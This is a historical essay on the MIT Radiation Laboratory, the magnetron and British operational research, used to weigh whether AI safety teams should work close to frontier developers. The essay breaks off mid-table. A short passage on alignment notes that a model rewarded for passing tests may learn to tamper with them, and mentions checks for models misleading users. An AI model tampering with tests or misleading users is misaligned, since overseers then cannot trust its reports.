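# The MIT Radiation Laboratory and Wartime Operational Research as Models of Urgent Applied Science

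## Radar, submarines and AI safety teams: the background

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States set thousands of civilian scientists to work on military problems, and two of the arrangements have since become models for urgent research. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought together physicists who built microwave radar (wavelengths of about 10 cm or less) and the officers who would use it. In Britain, scientists moved into the headquarters that ran the air and sea war, where they studied operations and advised commanders on improving them. The British called this work operational research (operations research in American usage). Some people who work on artificial intelligence now ask whether the researchers who look for dangers in new AI models should similarly work next to the teams that build and release them.

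### How radar works

A radar transmitter sends out a very short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, then switches off while a receiver picks up the echoes. The pulse travels to the target and back at the speed of light, *c*, which is about 300,000 km a second, so if the echo arrives after a time *t*, the range is *ct*/2. By 1939 Britain had a line of radar stations, called Chain Home, on its south and east coasts. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, gives its reach as about 150 miles (240 km) against an aircraft at 15,000 feet. An echo from that distance arrives 1.6 thousandths of a second after the pulse is sent (300,000 × 0.0016 ÷ 2 = 240).

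Direction is harder to measure. An aerial concentrates radio waves into a beam whose width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. A dish one metre across, working at 10 cm, gives a beam of about a tenth of a radian, or 6 degrees. Britain's first airborne sets worked at 1.5 metres and would have needed a dish 15 metres across for the same beam, nearly the wingspan of the Blenheim aircraft that carried them. Chain Home used waves of 10 metres and more, and needed tall masts for its aerials.

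A wide beam was a particular problem in the air, because much of it hit the ground. The ground directly below a fighter at 10,000 feet returns a strong echo after the delay that corresponds to 10,000 feet, and ground farther off fills in every longer delay. The astronomer Bernard Lovell recalled in *Complaining about the lack of facilities on the radar project* that, on the 1.5-metre sets he worked on, ground echoes blocked out everything farther away than the aircraft's height. A night fighter at 10,000 feet could thus detect a bomber only within about 3 km. E. G. Bowen, who led the airborne work, asked Lovell to find a way to make a transmitter for much shorter waves.

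### The cavity magnetron

Radar researchers knew that shorter waves would give sharper beams, allow smaller aerials and end the ground-echo problem. But the power that existing valves could generate fell quickly at wavelengths below 1.5 metres. The best American source at 10 cm, a valve called the klystron, gave about one watt, and Mark Oliphant, the professor of physics at Birmingham, wanted a thousand.

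John Randall and Harry Boot, of the University of Birmingham, generated microwaves with a type of valve called a magnetron. In a magnetron, a hot rod, the cathode, gives off electrons, and a metal cylinder around it, the anode, attracts them. A magnet bends their paths so that they circle the rod in a cloud. Randall and Boot used a solid copper block as the anode and cut cavities into it, each opening towards the cathode. The electrons feed energy into the cavities as they sweep past, and the cavities resonate at a wavelength set by their dimensions. Randall and Boot worked out the design in one afternoon in November 1939. On 21 February 1940 their first tube, with sealing wax at the joints and a pump running continuously to hold the vacuum, produced 400 watts at 9.8 cm.

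They were not the first to make such a device, as Redhead shows. Two Russian engineers had got 300 watts at 10 cm from a four-cavity magnetron in 1936–37, and the Japan Radio Company reached 500 watts by 1939. The Russian tube seems never to have gone into a radar set, and the Japanese lacked the magnet material and the factories to make their best version in quantity. The British anode formed part of the vacuum vessel, which made it easier to cool and to fit between the poles of a magnet, and there were people waiting to use the device. At Wembley the General Electric Company (GEC, a British firm unconnected with the American one) turned the laboratory tube into a sealed valve, drove it with high-voltage pulses and adopted a type of cathode that a French laboratory had shown would survive. When the radar laboratories asked for more samples, GEC's staff used the chamber of a Colt revolver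 as a drilling guide, because its holes happened to be the right size. According to the engineers' institution IET, the laboratory made the early valves itself because the need was too urgent to wait for a factory. By August 1940 tube number 12 was giving about 10 kilowatts.

### The Tizard Mission and the American paymasters

Britain could not make magnetrons, or radar sets to put them in, nearly as fast as it needed them. In early 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, rector of Imperial College and chairman of the committee that had started British radar, proposed that Britain give its military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. The United States was still neutral, and officials in London argued about the plan for months. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, gave final approval on 9 August.

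Tizard took six colleagues, among them Bowen and the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft, and a black metal deed box with manuals, blueprints and magnetron number 12. Bowen and Cockcroft first showed the magnetron on 19 September, in the Washington apartment of Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist who chaired the American committee on microwaves. The Americans had nothing like it, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recorded in his diary Loomis's verdict that the country was getting "infinitely more from the British than we could give them". On 6 October engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories switched the magnetron on and measured at least 10 kilowatts. They X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six, and summoned Bowen to explain. GEC had changed the design from one tube to the next and forgotten to correct the drawings.

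The committee that Loomis served was only three months old. On 12 June 1940, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution in Washington, took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt, who approved it in a fifteen-minute meeting. This led to the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body that chose and paid for weapons research outside Army and Navy laboratories. In mid-1941 the NDRC became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

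The NDRC had no power to run its own laboratories, so it contracted with universities and companies, whose scientists remained civilians and could turn down a military request they thought mistaken. After Loomis's group decided that the magnetron required a new central laboratory, the NDRC gave MIT a contract in October 1940. The Radiation Laboratory grew out of that contract, and by 2 December it had five American copies of magnetron number 12.

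### The submarine war

Britain could not feed itself and produced almost no oil, so it could fight only as long as merchant ships kept arriving. Germany tried to stop them, mostly with submarines, which the British called U-boats. The main defence was the convoy, a group of merchant ships that crossed the ocean together, escorted by warships.

The U-boats of the time were surface ships that could dive. On the surface they ran on diesel engines and could overtake most convoys. Underwater they ran on batteries at a few knots and eventually had to surface to recharge. They preferred to attack on the surface at night, when lookouts could hardly see them, and often in groups. Aircraft disrupted these attacks even when they sank nothing, because a submarine that dived to escape an aircraft usually lost the convoy. Radar let aircraft find surfaced submarines in the dark.

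Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy, wrote in his final report of 1945 that the Germans changed their tactics and equipment when Allied aircraft began to use radar, the Allies changed theirs in reply, and the side that reacted faster had the advantage. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) reprints part of the report. According to figures in the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, 193 U-boats were sunk in the 44 months to April 1943 and 100 in the next three months, a rise from about four a month to more than thirty. Historians still dispute how much new ships, long-range aircraft, codebreaking, radar and operational research each contributed to that change.

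The Army's Anti-Aircraft Command, which ran the guns and searchlights that defended Britain, gained a group of scientists in September 1940. Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that patrolled the sea against U-boats and enemy shipping, gained one in March 1941. The RAF's Bomber Command, which attacked Germany, mostly at night, gained its group in September 1941. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, set up its own in January 1942. The physicist Patrick Blackett started all of these groups except Bomber Command's, and his rules for advising a commander shaped the rest.

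### What operational research is

Operational research began with radar. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), A. P. Rowe, the superintendent of the radar laboratory at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast, seems to have coined the term around the time of the 1938 air exercises. A small team under E. C. Williams was studying how reports from the Chain Home stations became plots on a map. The stations measured distance well but direction badly, as expected at such long wavelengths. Williams's team found that plotters did best when they largely ignored the bearings, took the ranges from two stations and marked the point where the two arcs crossed. The team also compared radar operators and found that RAF personnel with six months' practice outperformed the scientists who had developed the system.

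None of this required new equipment, which distinguishes operations research from weapons design. Philip Morse and George Kimball, who had worked in the US Navy's operations research group, defined the subject as a scientific way of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". They wrote that an engineer advises the people who build equipment, while an operations research worker advises the people who use it. The executive still makes the decision, because it also involves politics, morale and tradition, which nobody can put into numbers.

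Morse and Kimball's simplest example concerns soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at a field station with two tubs for washing and two for rinsing. An operations research worker on his first day there noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing. If a wash takes three minutes and a rinse takes one, two washing tubs handle two soldiers every three minutes, and the rinsing tubs are idle most of the time. He suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, which could handle three soldiers every three minutes. On most days the queue disappeared. They concede that anyone could have seen the answer. Soldiers in the line may well have seen it, but they had no way to reach the person who could move the tubs.

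When war came, the staff of the radar laboratory at Bawdsey were to move to Scotland. Rowe and a squadron leader, R. G. Hart, arranged informally for a few scientists to stay in the south, at the headquarters of Fighter Command, and its commander, Sir Hugh Dowding, asked for a permanent section. The Air Ministry gives three reasons for this unusual step: hardly anyone outside the laboratory understood radar, technical officers tended to care more about the equipment than about what its use implied, and scientists at the headquarters could tell the laboratory what to develop next. INFORMS's *The Origins of OR* records that by 1941 the term "operational research" covered advice on tactics and planning in general, including problems in which new technology played little part.

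Officers and scientists took time to get used to the arrangement. In a lecture of November 1945, reissued online as Appleton (2019), the physicist Sir Edward Appleton recalled that each was at first "a little suspicious of the other". But when Fighter Command's section moved briefly in 1943 from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, away from the operations and intelligence branches, its work soon fell below standard, according to the Air Ministry's account. The ministry's historians relied mainly on accounts that the sections wrote after the war, so this evidence comes from people who believed in the method.

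Working closely with a command also limited what scientists could tell outsiders. In June 1943 Harold Larnder, who had led the first section at Fighter Command, set out the rules for Coastal Command's reports. Inside the command, he wrote, a scientist enjoyed "the one supreme privilege of the court jester of old" and could say what nobody else could. A report needed the command's permission to circulate outside it. Larnder gave the example of an investigation that finds the best way to use a device and also finds that the command has been using it badly. He said the version for outsiders should include the first finding but nothing that would let them work out the second.

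### The question about AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their engineers adjust a very large set of numbers until a model predicts text well, then train it further on feedback about its answers and its performance on tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Nobody can tell from those numbers everything the finished model will do, so the companies have to find out, largely by testing.

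Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever scores well. A model rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to repair programs or to tamper with the tests.

"Safety team" here means the researchers who test and reduce the risks of a frontier developer's models. They may be the company's employees or outsiders it gives access to. They check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, look for signs that it misleads its users, develop training methods and monitoring to prevent such behaviour, and advise on whether a model is fit for release.

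The case for putting an AI safety team close to development resembles the case for the Stanmore section. Researchers inside the company can study a model before its public release, see its training records, and speak to the people who will decide whether to release it. Outside researchers may get only the finished product and a deadline for studying it. The case against resembles Larnder's memorandum. The company pays the team, earns money from the release under review, and can decide which findings to publish. Critics add that techniques for making a model obey instructions also make it a better product, so a safety team may speed up the development it is worried about.

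AI safety teams may not be in the same position as Coastal Command's scientists. Coastal Command and its scientists wanted the same thing and could count the submarines they sank. People disagree about how far a safety team and its employer share a goal, and about what the team could count to measure its progress.

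## The MIT Radiation Laboratory: from thirty physicists to 3,900 staff

MIT was the third choice of site. The new laboratory needed an airfield for testing radar in aircraft and a harbour for testing it against ships. Loomis's committee first considered a Carnegie Institution laboratory in Washington, but another defence project had already moved in. It then settled on an Army hangar in the same city, but the Army withdrew the offer just before the NDRC was due to approve the plan. Karl Compton, MIT's president and the NDRC member responsible for detection, told the story in Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the laboratory's technical series. Bush and Loomis asked him whether MIT could find 11,000 square feet of floor space and the use of a National Guard hangar at Boston's airport. He telephoned his vice-president, who confirmed within a few hours that it could. Compton later considered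 the loss of the Washington sites a blessing, since neither could have held the laboratory as it grew. At the time, though, he worried about the effect on the campus, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT set up after the war.

### Ten weeks to a working radar

The NDRC approved an initial $455,000 on 25 October 1940, but MIT and the government did not finalize the contract until February 1941, and MIT paid the bills in the meantime. Even after that, every voucher had to pass through the government's accounting office, so the government always owed MIT money, eventually several million dollars, which MIT covered from its endowment. When speed mattered, MIT also bought equipment without waiting for the usual procedures, and the government refused to reimburse some of those purchases.

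In spring 1941 the laboratory risked losing its staff because its funding for the next year was not settled. The scientists were on one-year leave from other universities, which wanted to know by March or April whether they would return in the autumn, but Congress did not vote the next year's funds until the end of June. MIT's executive committee guaranteed half a million dollars in salaries, about half the sum required. Compton, with Bush's permission, explained the problem to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who guaranteed the other half. The laboratory never had to draw on Rockefeller's pledge, but Compton believed the pledge had kept the staff together.

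Loomis's committee hired mainly physicists because radio engineers were already joining industry's war programmes, few engineers had worked with microwaves, and the British had done well with physicists. To find recruits, the committee turned to Ernest Lawrence of the University of California, the leading figure in cyclotrons, which accelerate atomic particles. Cyclotrons, like radar, need circuits that deliver large pulses of high-frequency power, so Lawrence's former students and colleagues already knew part of the job. Lawrence declined to be director, and the post went to Lee DuBridge, a nuclear physicist from the University of Rochester.

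At the end of October about 600 scientists came to Boston for a conference on applied nuclear physics. Loomis and Compton took some two dozen of them to lunch and had them sign secrecy agreements before explaining what the laboratory was for. They named it after Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley so that outsiders would assume it did nuclear physics, which then seemed too immature to matter in the war. The disguise also worked on future recruits. In *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*, on the engineering history website ETHW, Tape, a physicist from Cornell's cyclotron, recalled that before he joined in February 1942 he knew nothing about radar, only that there was a laboratory at MIT and that a senior colleague, Robert Bacher, had gone there.

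About 15 physicists met at MIT on 10 November, and roughly one new person arrived each day. They formed seven groups, most of which worked on a single part of a radar, such as the aerial or the receiver, and an eighth to put the parts together. On 4 January 1941, two days before their own deadline, they switched on a complete set on the roof of an MIT building. It had separate aerials for transmitting and receiving, with a screen between them. Within minutes it picked up echoes from the buildings of Boston across the river.

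That set could not go into an aircraft, which has room for only one aerial. A single aerial needs a switch that protects the receiver's delicate crystal detector while the transmitter sends its pulse, then lets the echo through. An echo from 1.5 km away returns after 10 millionths of a second (2 × 1.5 ÷ 300,000), so the switch has to recover in less time. Jim Lawson, one of the few recruits with a strong background in amateur radio, had a switch working by 10 January, with a klystron tube as the buffer. DuBridge telegraphed Washington that the laboratory had "succeeded with one eye". In 1953 he dated the first working set to mid-January, which fits the single-aerial set better than the earlier one.

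### From night fighters to submarines

Britain's first request was for a 10-cm radar for night fighters, and Loomis's committee made this airborne interception set the most urgent of the laboratory's three founding projects. The other two were a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, which became the SCR-584, and a long-range navigation system, later called Loran.

The night-fighter radar flew on 10 March 1941, in a B-18 bomber with a Plexiglas nose that let microwaves through. In June the laboratory sent a set to England for comparison with the British one. The American set had the stronger transmitter but the worse receiver, and a set combining the American transmitter with the British receiver outperformed both. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the American design for production. Yet DuBridge wrote in Henney's volume that the project mattered less in the war than the many others that grew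 out of it.

Anti-submarine radar was one of these, and it came about partly by luck. On 27 March a test flight with Bowen aboard diverted to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the radar picked up surfaced submarines three miles away. Nobody had made detecting submarines a priority, but by the summer Britain badly needed to do it, because U-boats operating from French ports were sinking merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them.

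Some aircraft already carried longer-wave radar for finding ships, but it detected submarines poorly. Waves on the sea return echoes, called clutter, and a radar receives clutter from the whole strip of water that its beam covers at a given range. At 5 km, a beam a tenth of a radian wide covers a strip about 500 metres across. A beam five times as wide covers 2.5 km, so the radar receives five times as much clutter along with the submarine's echo. A U-boat with a suitable receiver could also detect the longer waves and dive before the aircraft arrived.

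In July 1941 Denis Robinson came from the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the main British radar laboratory, with instructions to shift the Americans' work towards detecting submarines. DuBridge began to run down the night-fighter work, the priority agreed with the Tizard Mission about ten months earlier. By autumn the laboratory had at least five projects for finding ships and submarines from the air, each for a different type of aircraft. It also installed a radar set on the destroyer USS *Semmes* with a new kind of display, the plan position indicator, which draws a map of the surroundings with the ship at its centre. In thick fog the crew used it to lead three submarines into harbour, finding buoys that the lookouts could not see. The Navy ordered a production version from Raytheon.

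The United States entered the war in December 1941, and U-boats were soon attacking ships along its Atlantic coast. In January and February 1942 Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours but attacked only four U-boats. DuBridge made radar for detecting submarines the laboratory's highest priority. That February ten B-18s arrived at Boston's airport for the laboratory's staff to fit with microwave sets. In spring 1943 U-boats still carried receivers that could not detect 10-cm waves, which contributed to their losses.

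### Three thousand people

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, DuBridge had half expected to close the laboratory during 1942. Afterwards he sold his house in Rochester and moved to the Boston area. He and his group leaders spent three months arguing about what the laboratory should become. Radar for combat required engineering for mass production, hand-building small batches of sets, installation, training, field repairs and analysis of how the equipment performed. DuBridge estimated that this would take 3,000 people, six times the staff he had.

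Loomis's committee, which supervised the laboratory, included representatives of the large electrical manufacturers. Some of them objected that the laboratory was encroaching on industry's business and was not the right kind of organisation for engineering. They had a commercial interest in saying so, though they were right that physicists had little experience of designing for factory production. Loomis wanted the laboratory to "follow through" on what it invented, and the committee sided with him.

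Staff also disagreed about how to divide so many people. Bowen, drawing on the experience of TRE, proposed three independent units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each handling its own components. The component researchers wanted to keep divisions that specialised in parts such as receivers or aerials, because practical feedback drove their best work. In March 1942 DuBridge adopted a mixture, with some divisions developing components and others designing complete radars for a particular use. He and his senior colleagues picked the strongest scientists available and built the divisions around them, so the structure changed when people left. Two of the first division heads, Bacher and Kenneth Bainbridge, went to Los Alamos to work on the atomic bomb. The groups designing complete radars depended on the component groups. This caused friction between people with different priorities, but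 they also learned a good deal from each other.

If a staff grows from *N*₁ to *N*₂ in *t* months, it doubles every *t* ÷ log₂(*N*₂/*N*₁) months. The laboratory's figures give:

| Date | People | Doubling time since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-December 1940 | about 30 | |
| December 1941 | over 400 | 3 months |
| End of 1942 | over 1,000 | 10 months |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | 16 months |

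The staff doubled about every five months over the first two years. It grew fastest in percentage terms before the United States entered the war, when the director still doubted that the laboratory had a future. But the number of people added each month kept rising, from about 30 in 1941 to nearly 50 in 1942 and 90 after that.

The first figure in the table is a little misleading because it counts only physicists. In August 1945 the staff of 3,897 consisted of 1,189 scientists and engineers, 1,301 other men and 1,407 other women. The scientific staff had grown from 30 to 1,189 in 56 months, doubling every ten or eleven months. Women made up 36 per cent of the total, and some held research posts. As the draft took male technicians and draughtsmen, the laboratory trained women to replace them, and by the end of the war about as many women did this work as held secretarial and clerical jobs.

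MIT received $106.8 million in research contracts from the OSRD, 23 per cent of the agency's research spending. The Radiation Laboratory accounted for 94 per cent of MIT's government contracts, or about $100 million. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory was spending close to $4 million a month at its peak in 1945, nearly nine times the initial grant.

### Who decided, and who was in the building

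F. Wheeler Loomis, DuBridge's associate director and no relation to Alfred Loomis, handled staff and administration. A member of the laboratory summed up how the two men worked together: "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" A Steering Committee of the directors and division heads met every week and grew to about twenty people, only a few of them from MIT. The committee set priorities among projects after consulting Army and Navy representatives, then left the research teams to decide how to carry them out.

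Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1944, headed the Research Division, and anyone in the laboratory could take a technical problem to him. DuBridge recalled in Henney's volume that true research was only a small part of the work, and that it was always a struggle to protect long-range problems from the demand for equipment. The laboratory's magnetron group, with Raytheon's model shop, had a tube working at 3 cm as early as spring 1941, and some of the best later sets used that wavelength. The harder step to 1 cm depended heavily on a second laboratory, at Columbia, whose research groups Rabi also led. Although DuBridge otherwise believed strongly in keeping researchers close to the users, he thought Columbia did so well partly because he and his colleagues had deliberately kept it away from the equipment work at MIT.

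The Army and Navy both opened permanent liaison offices at the laboratory, and the Navy's grew to about thirty officers. By early 1945 an average of fifty officers came every day for meetings. Bowen, and later Robinson, represented the British. Laboratory scientists travelled to bases, proving grounds and eventually the battlefronts, where they installed sets, trained crews and reported problems to the designers in Cambridge. In September 1943 the laboratory opened a British branch next to TRE at Great Malvern. It eventually had about 100 people, most of them at air bases in Britain and on the continent.

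None of these officers could give the laboratory orders, which Bush thought essential. In his foreword to the 1968 edition of Baxter's *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of the OSRD, he wrote that this independence allowed its scientists to start projects as well as give advice. Bush had designed the system and was not a neutral judge of it, but he also warned readers not to assume that an organisation that had worked once would work again under new conditions.

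### Selling radar to the services

DuBridge wrote that the laboratory followed the course of the war and tried to work out what the services would need without waiting for official requests. It often had to do strenuous "selling" to convince them.

In August 1941 Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist and pilot, watched the prototype gun-laying radar on the laboratory's roof follow an aircraft automatically. He reasoned that a radar accurate enough to shoot an aircraft down should be accurate enough to help it land. A controller on the ground would read the radar and talk the pilot down by radio. Unlike existing blind-landing systems, this would need no special equipment in the aircraft and would not require a tired pilot to read instruments. The first trials failed because the radar sometimes locked on to the aircraft's reflection in the ground and placed the aircraft below the runway. Alvarez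 and Alfred Loomis changed the design to use one radar for managing traffic and two with narrow 3-cm beams, one measuring height and the other direction. A single set worked well in field tests in England in 1943, and there was then demand for it in every theatre of war.

Alvarez's other idea, a few months after Pearl Harbor, was a very large warning radar called Microwave Early Warning. Its 7.6-metre-wide aerial produced a beam of only 0.8 degrees, and the radar could detect aircraft 300 km away. General Electric could not deliver production sets before early 1945, so the laboratory built five by hand. The first went to the coast of Devon. In March 1944, before engineers had connected its communications, trainee operators noticed a formation of aircraft far out over the Atlantic. The aircraft were fourteen American bombers with 140 men aboard, lost and preparing to ditch, and controllers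 guided them home.

The laboratory had convinced the head of the Army Air Forces, who sent the fourth set to Saipan, the Pacific island from which American bombers attacked Japan. But officers on the island decided whether to use it, and it sat in crates for months. The air commander there wanted to save it for Iwo Jima, once American troops had taken it, and the Navy considered Saipan's existing defences adequate. On 27 November 1944 Japanese aircraft came in under the beams of the older radar. That attack and those that followed destroyed eleven bombers and killed 45 Americans. The new set came fully into operation on 3 January 1945.

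Scientists also tried to anticipate needs through a radar committee under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on which Compton, DuBridge and Alfred Loomis sat as civilians, with Rabi as chief analyst. Compton described an imaginary campaign the committee worked through, in which an army crossed the Atlantic, landed in North Africa, moved along the coast and fought its way up Italy. At each stage the members asked whether radar would do the job better than any other method, and whether a suitable set existed or would have to be developed. Compton said they knew of no such military plan, and he dated the exercise to early 1943. Allied troops had landed in North Africa the previous November, so either his date or his claim that they knew of no such plan must be wrong.

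### Strains

The laboratory based academics' salaries on what their home universities had paid them, while people from industry earned more. By 1942 the differences were so large that administrators feared a collapse in morale and began to give selective merit increases.

The draft caused more trouble. Microwave radar was so new that the laboratory relied on young scientists, whom the Army wanted as soldiers. In spring 1944 the official who ran the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty of them. Compton protested to the under-secretary of war that morale was at "an all-time low" and that his best colleagues did nine-tenths of their worrying about the draft. The men stayed after Bush and the OSRD intervened.

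Even when a manufacturer copied a prototype exactly, the resulting radar could perform differently from the original, so production sets often needed extensive redesign. Many suppliers were also new to the field, and the military got its waveguide parts (the metal pipes that carry microwaves inside a radar) from a maker of car locks. Military research branches considered their work finished once a device had passed a demonstration, but procurement agencies did not want anything that was not yet standardised for mass production. The laboratory covered the period between demonstration and standardisation with crash production in its own model shop.

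Some large projects contributed little to the war. A programme for aiming guns automatically from aircraft saw no significant combat. In its own review, the laboratory blamed overambitious designs, overworked military testers, changing tactics and the division of responsibility between the radar and gunsight developers, who worked under separate parts of the NDRC. Project Cadillac, an attempt to put radar in an aircraft so that ships could detect targets beyond their horizon, was the laboratory's largest project. The Navy requested it in February 1944 and the first production system arrived in March 1945, which was quick but too late to affect the outcome of the war. By summer 1945 the project took about a fifth of all technical staff time.

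### Closing down and writing it up

The laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, after 62 months. Its director, DuBridge, called it a "quasi-governmental agency" that was demobilising, much like the forces it had served (*History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, 1946). Most of the scientists returned to universities. According to MIT News, a division for basic research continued at MIT and became part of a new Research Laboratory of Electronics in July 1946.

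Both MIT News and AIP's catalogue entry *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* credit the laboratory with designing almost half the radar used in the Second World War. This claim seems to be based on a narrower figure for US spending. Equipment designed by the laboratory accounted for about $1.35 billion, or 48 per cent, of the $2.8 billion that the United States spent on radar. Industrial companies built nearly all of this equipment.

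In autumn 1944 Rabi started to worry that if the staff went home, only Bell Telephone Laboratories would know the whole technology. He proposed a set of books to preserve the knowledge. Some staff were angry that he wanted them to write while soldiers were dying in the winter fighting in Europe, and work stopped until the following spring. After Japan surrendered, about 250 people stayed on as authors and editors. The OSRD set aside $500,000 and allowed six months for 27 technical manuscripts. Louis Ridenour, the editor-in-chief, estimated that the work would take 75 typists, 100 draughtsmen and a ton and a half of paper, and said his estimates proved surprisingly accurate.

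The publisher, McGraw-Hill, agreed to pay the authors' royalties to the US Treasury and to give up its copyright on each volume after ten years. Military officers checked each manuscript for secrets, and lawyers checked it for claims that might weaken the government's patents. The volumes, including the index, came out between 1947 and 1953. They also covered work done elsewhere, and a British scientist joined the editors to ensure they included TRE's results. Bell's engineers read the manuscripts for errors. John Pierce of Bell, reviewing four early volumes in 1948, called them "mines of information" but thought their organisation suffered from having many authors with an assigned task and a deadline. McGraw-Hill had sold more than 150,000 copies by 1951.

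The series described how to build a radar but contained little about how to run a laboratory. Henry Guerlac, a historian of science, took on that subject when the laboratory employed him from 1943 to 1946 to write its history. He finished a draft, *History of radar in World War II* (Guerlac, 1947), and later historians have taken many of their figures on the laboratory's staff and money from it. DuBridge complained in 1953 that nobody had found a way to publish it, and it did not appear as a book until 1987.

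## Anti-Aircraft Command and Blackett's rules for advising commanders

When the Radiation Laboratory started work on a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, British gunners already had a cruder one but still missed nearly everything at night. Their commander, General Sir Frederick Pile, described his difficulties in an official despatch published in The London Gazette (1947). He had 695 of an approved 2,232 heavy guns in September 1939 and 1,200 by July 1940. The Army sent the best recruits elsewhere. In the first three months of the air battle, 70,000 new men got their first anti-aircraft training on gun sites, most of which were constantly in action.

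The German air force began its heavy bombing of London on 7 September 1940. According to Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Aircraft Weapons*, 264 guns defended the city that day. Pile doubled the number within 48 hours and told the crews to fire every round they could, even at aircraft they could not see or identify.

### Aiming at an aircraft nobody can see

A shell needed 20 or 30 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. An aircraft at 300 miles an hour covers about two miles in 25 seconds, so the gunners had to aim about two miles ahead of it and set the fuse to burst the shell on arrival. A mechanical calculator called a predictor worked out where to aim. Its crew followed the aircraft through telescopes, and the predictor used the aircraft's movement to calculate its course and speed, then the settings for the guns.

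At night the crew usually had nothing to follow. Sir Sholto Douglas, who took over Fighter Command in November 1940 and had operational control of Pile's guns, listed the ways of aiming in the dark in his despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1948): searchlights, a mixture of early radar and sound locators, or sound locators alone. Sound locators were large horns that operators used to listen for engines, and the searchlights relied on them too. Sound takes about 14 seconds to travel down from 16,000 feet. In that time a bomber at 300 miles an hour flies more than a mile, so the operators were always pointing at a place the bomber had left.

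A radar echo comes back almost at once, and some batteries had gun-laying radar from the start. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division covered the Thames Estuary and the south-east coast. According to its report *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941), it had 21 sets in August 1940 and 35 by October. The sets gave an aircraft's bearing and distance, but an attachment for measuring elevation came only after the night raids on London had begun. The readings were also much rougher than a telescope's, and the predictors could not handle them.

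### Blackett's Circus

Pile credited the physiologist A. V. Hill with finding him scientists. One was Patrick Blackett, who arrived at the command's headquarters at Stanmore in August 1940. Blackett was a nuclear physicist, but he had been a naval gunnery officer in the First World War and fought at Jutland, so he knew both the problems of gunnery and the kind of people who dealt with them.

Blackett could not recruit many physicists because the radar laboratories were taking them. His group of eleven, which became known as Blackett's Circus, included three physiologists, two mathematicians, an astrophysicist, a surveyor and an Army officer. Physiologists suited the work because operators had to follow a flickering radar trace by hand for hours at night, so much of the error in aiming came from people rather than circuits.

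The International Churchill Society (2022) lists among the group's problems how to smooth the radar's rough plots so that predictors built for visual data could use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor calculates speed from two positions measured five seconds apart, and radar errors make the distance between them wrong by 50 metres. The speed is then wrong by 10 metres a second, and over a 25-second flight the shell bursts 250 metres from the aircraft. If the positions are 20 seconds apart, the same error puts the burst only about 60 metres out. But a longer interval also gives the pilot more time to turn, and the predictor then aims along a course he has left. The right amount of smoothing depends on how large the radar's errors are and how often pilots turn, and measuring both requires records of real engagements.

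Scientists also went to live on the gun sites. Pile's command set up a radio school at Petersham that trained officers and civilian scientists, many of them straight from university. They then advised the artillery officers at the sites. Pile wrote in The London Gazette that he eventually had many hundreds of scientists, but never enough.

### Four guns or eight

The group also studied how much to concentrate the guns. A heavy gun site normally had four guns, and there were not enough radar sets for every site. The Army could keep its four-gun batteries and leave many without radar, or combine them into batteries of eight that shared a set.

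A force with 120 guns and 15 radar sets, figures chosen for easy arithmetic, could form 30 batteries of four guns, half of them with radar. If a gun without radar is a quarter as effective as a gun with it, the 60 guns with radar and the 60 without are together worth 75 guns with radar. The same force could instead form 15 batteries of eight guns, all with radar, which would be worth the full 120, or 60 per cent more.

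Fifteen sites of eight guns leave wider gaps than 30 sites of four, but each gun's range is the same, so a bomber on a random course still comes within range of the same number of guns on average. The fire is more uneven, with some bombers facing eight guns at once and others facing none. This matters if a gap lies over a dockyard, but it matters little if the aim is to shoot down as many aircraft as possible. On this reasoning, eight-gun sites are better than four-gun sites whenever radar improves the shooting by a lot.

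Concentration failed with searchlights. Late in 1940 Douglas and Pile grouped them in threes to light up bombers more strongly, but the groups were too far apart to keep a bomber lit continuously. Night fighters still failed to intercept, and low-flying raiders slipped between the groups. In September 1941, according to Pile's despatch in The London Gazette, the command went back to single lights. It spaced them by calculating the area within which a fighter pilot could catch a bomber using only his eyes and the beams. Unlike a gun, which can do its job in the minute a bomber is in range, a pilot chasing a bomber needs light along the whole route.

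### Rounds per bird

The standard measure of the guns' performance was rounds per bird, the number of shells fired for each aircraft destroyed. In the usual account, it fell from about 20,000 to 4,000. *Operations Research* (2019), an online history, credits the Circus with the improvement and gives a starting point of over 20,000. Good evidence supports a large fall, but published starting figures vary enormously. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's appendix gives figures for the whole command based on the aircraft that gunners claimed, while Spartacus Educational gives estimates of the aircraft that heavy guns actually brought down.

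| Month | Rounds per aircraft claimed, all guns | Rounds per aircraft brought down, heavy guns (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1940 | 344 | |
| August 1940 | 232 | |
| September 1940 | 1,798 | 30,000 |
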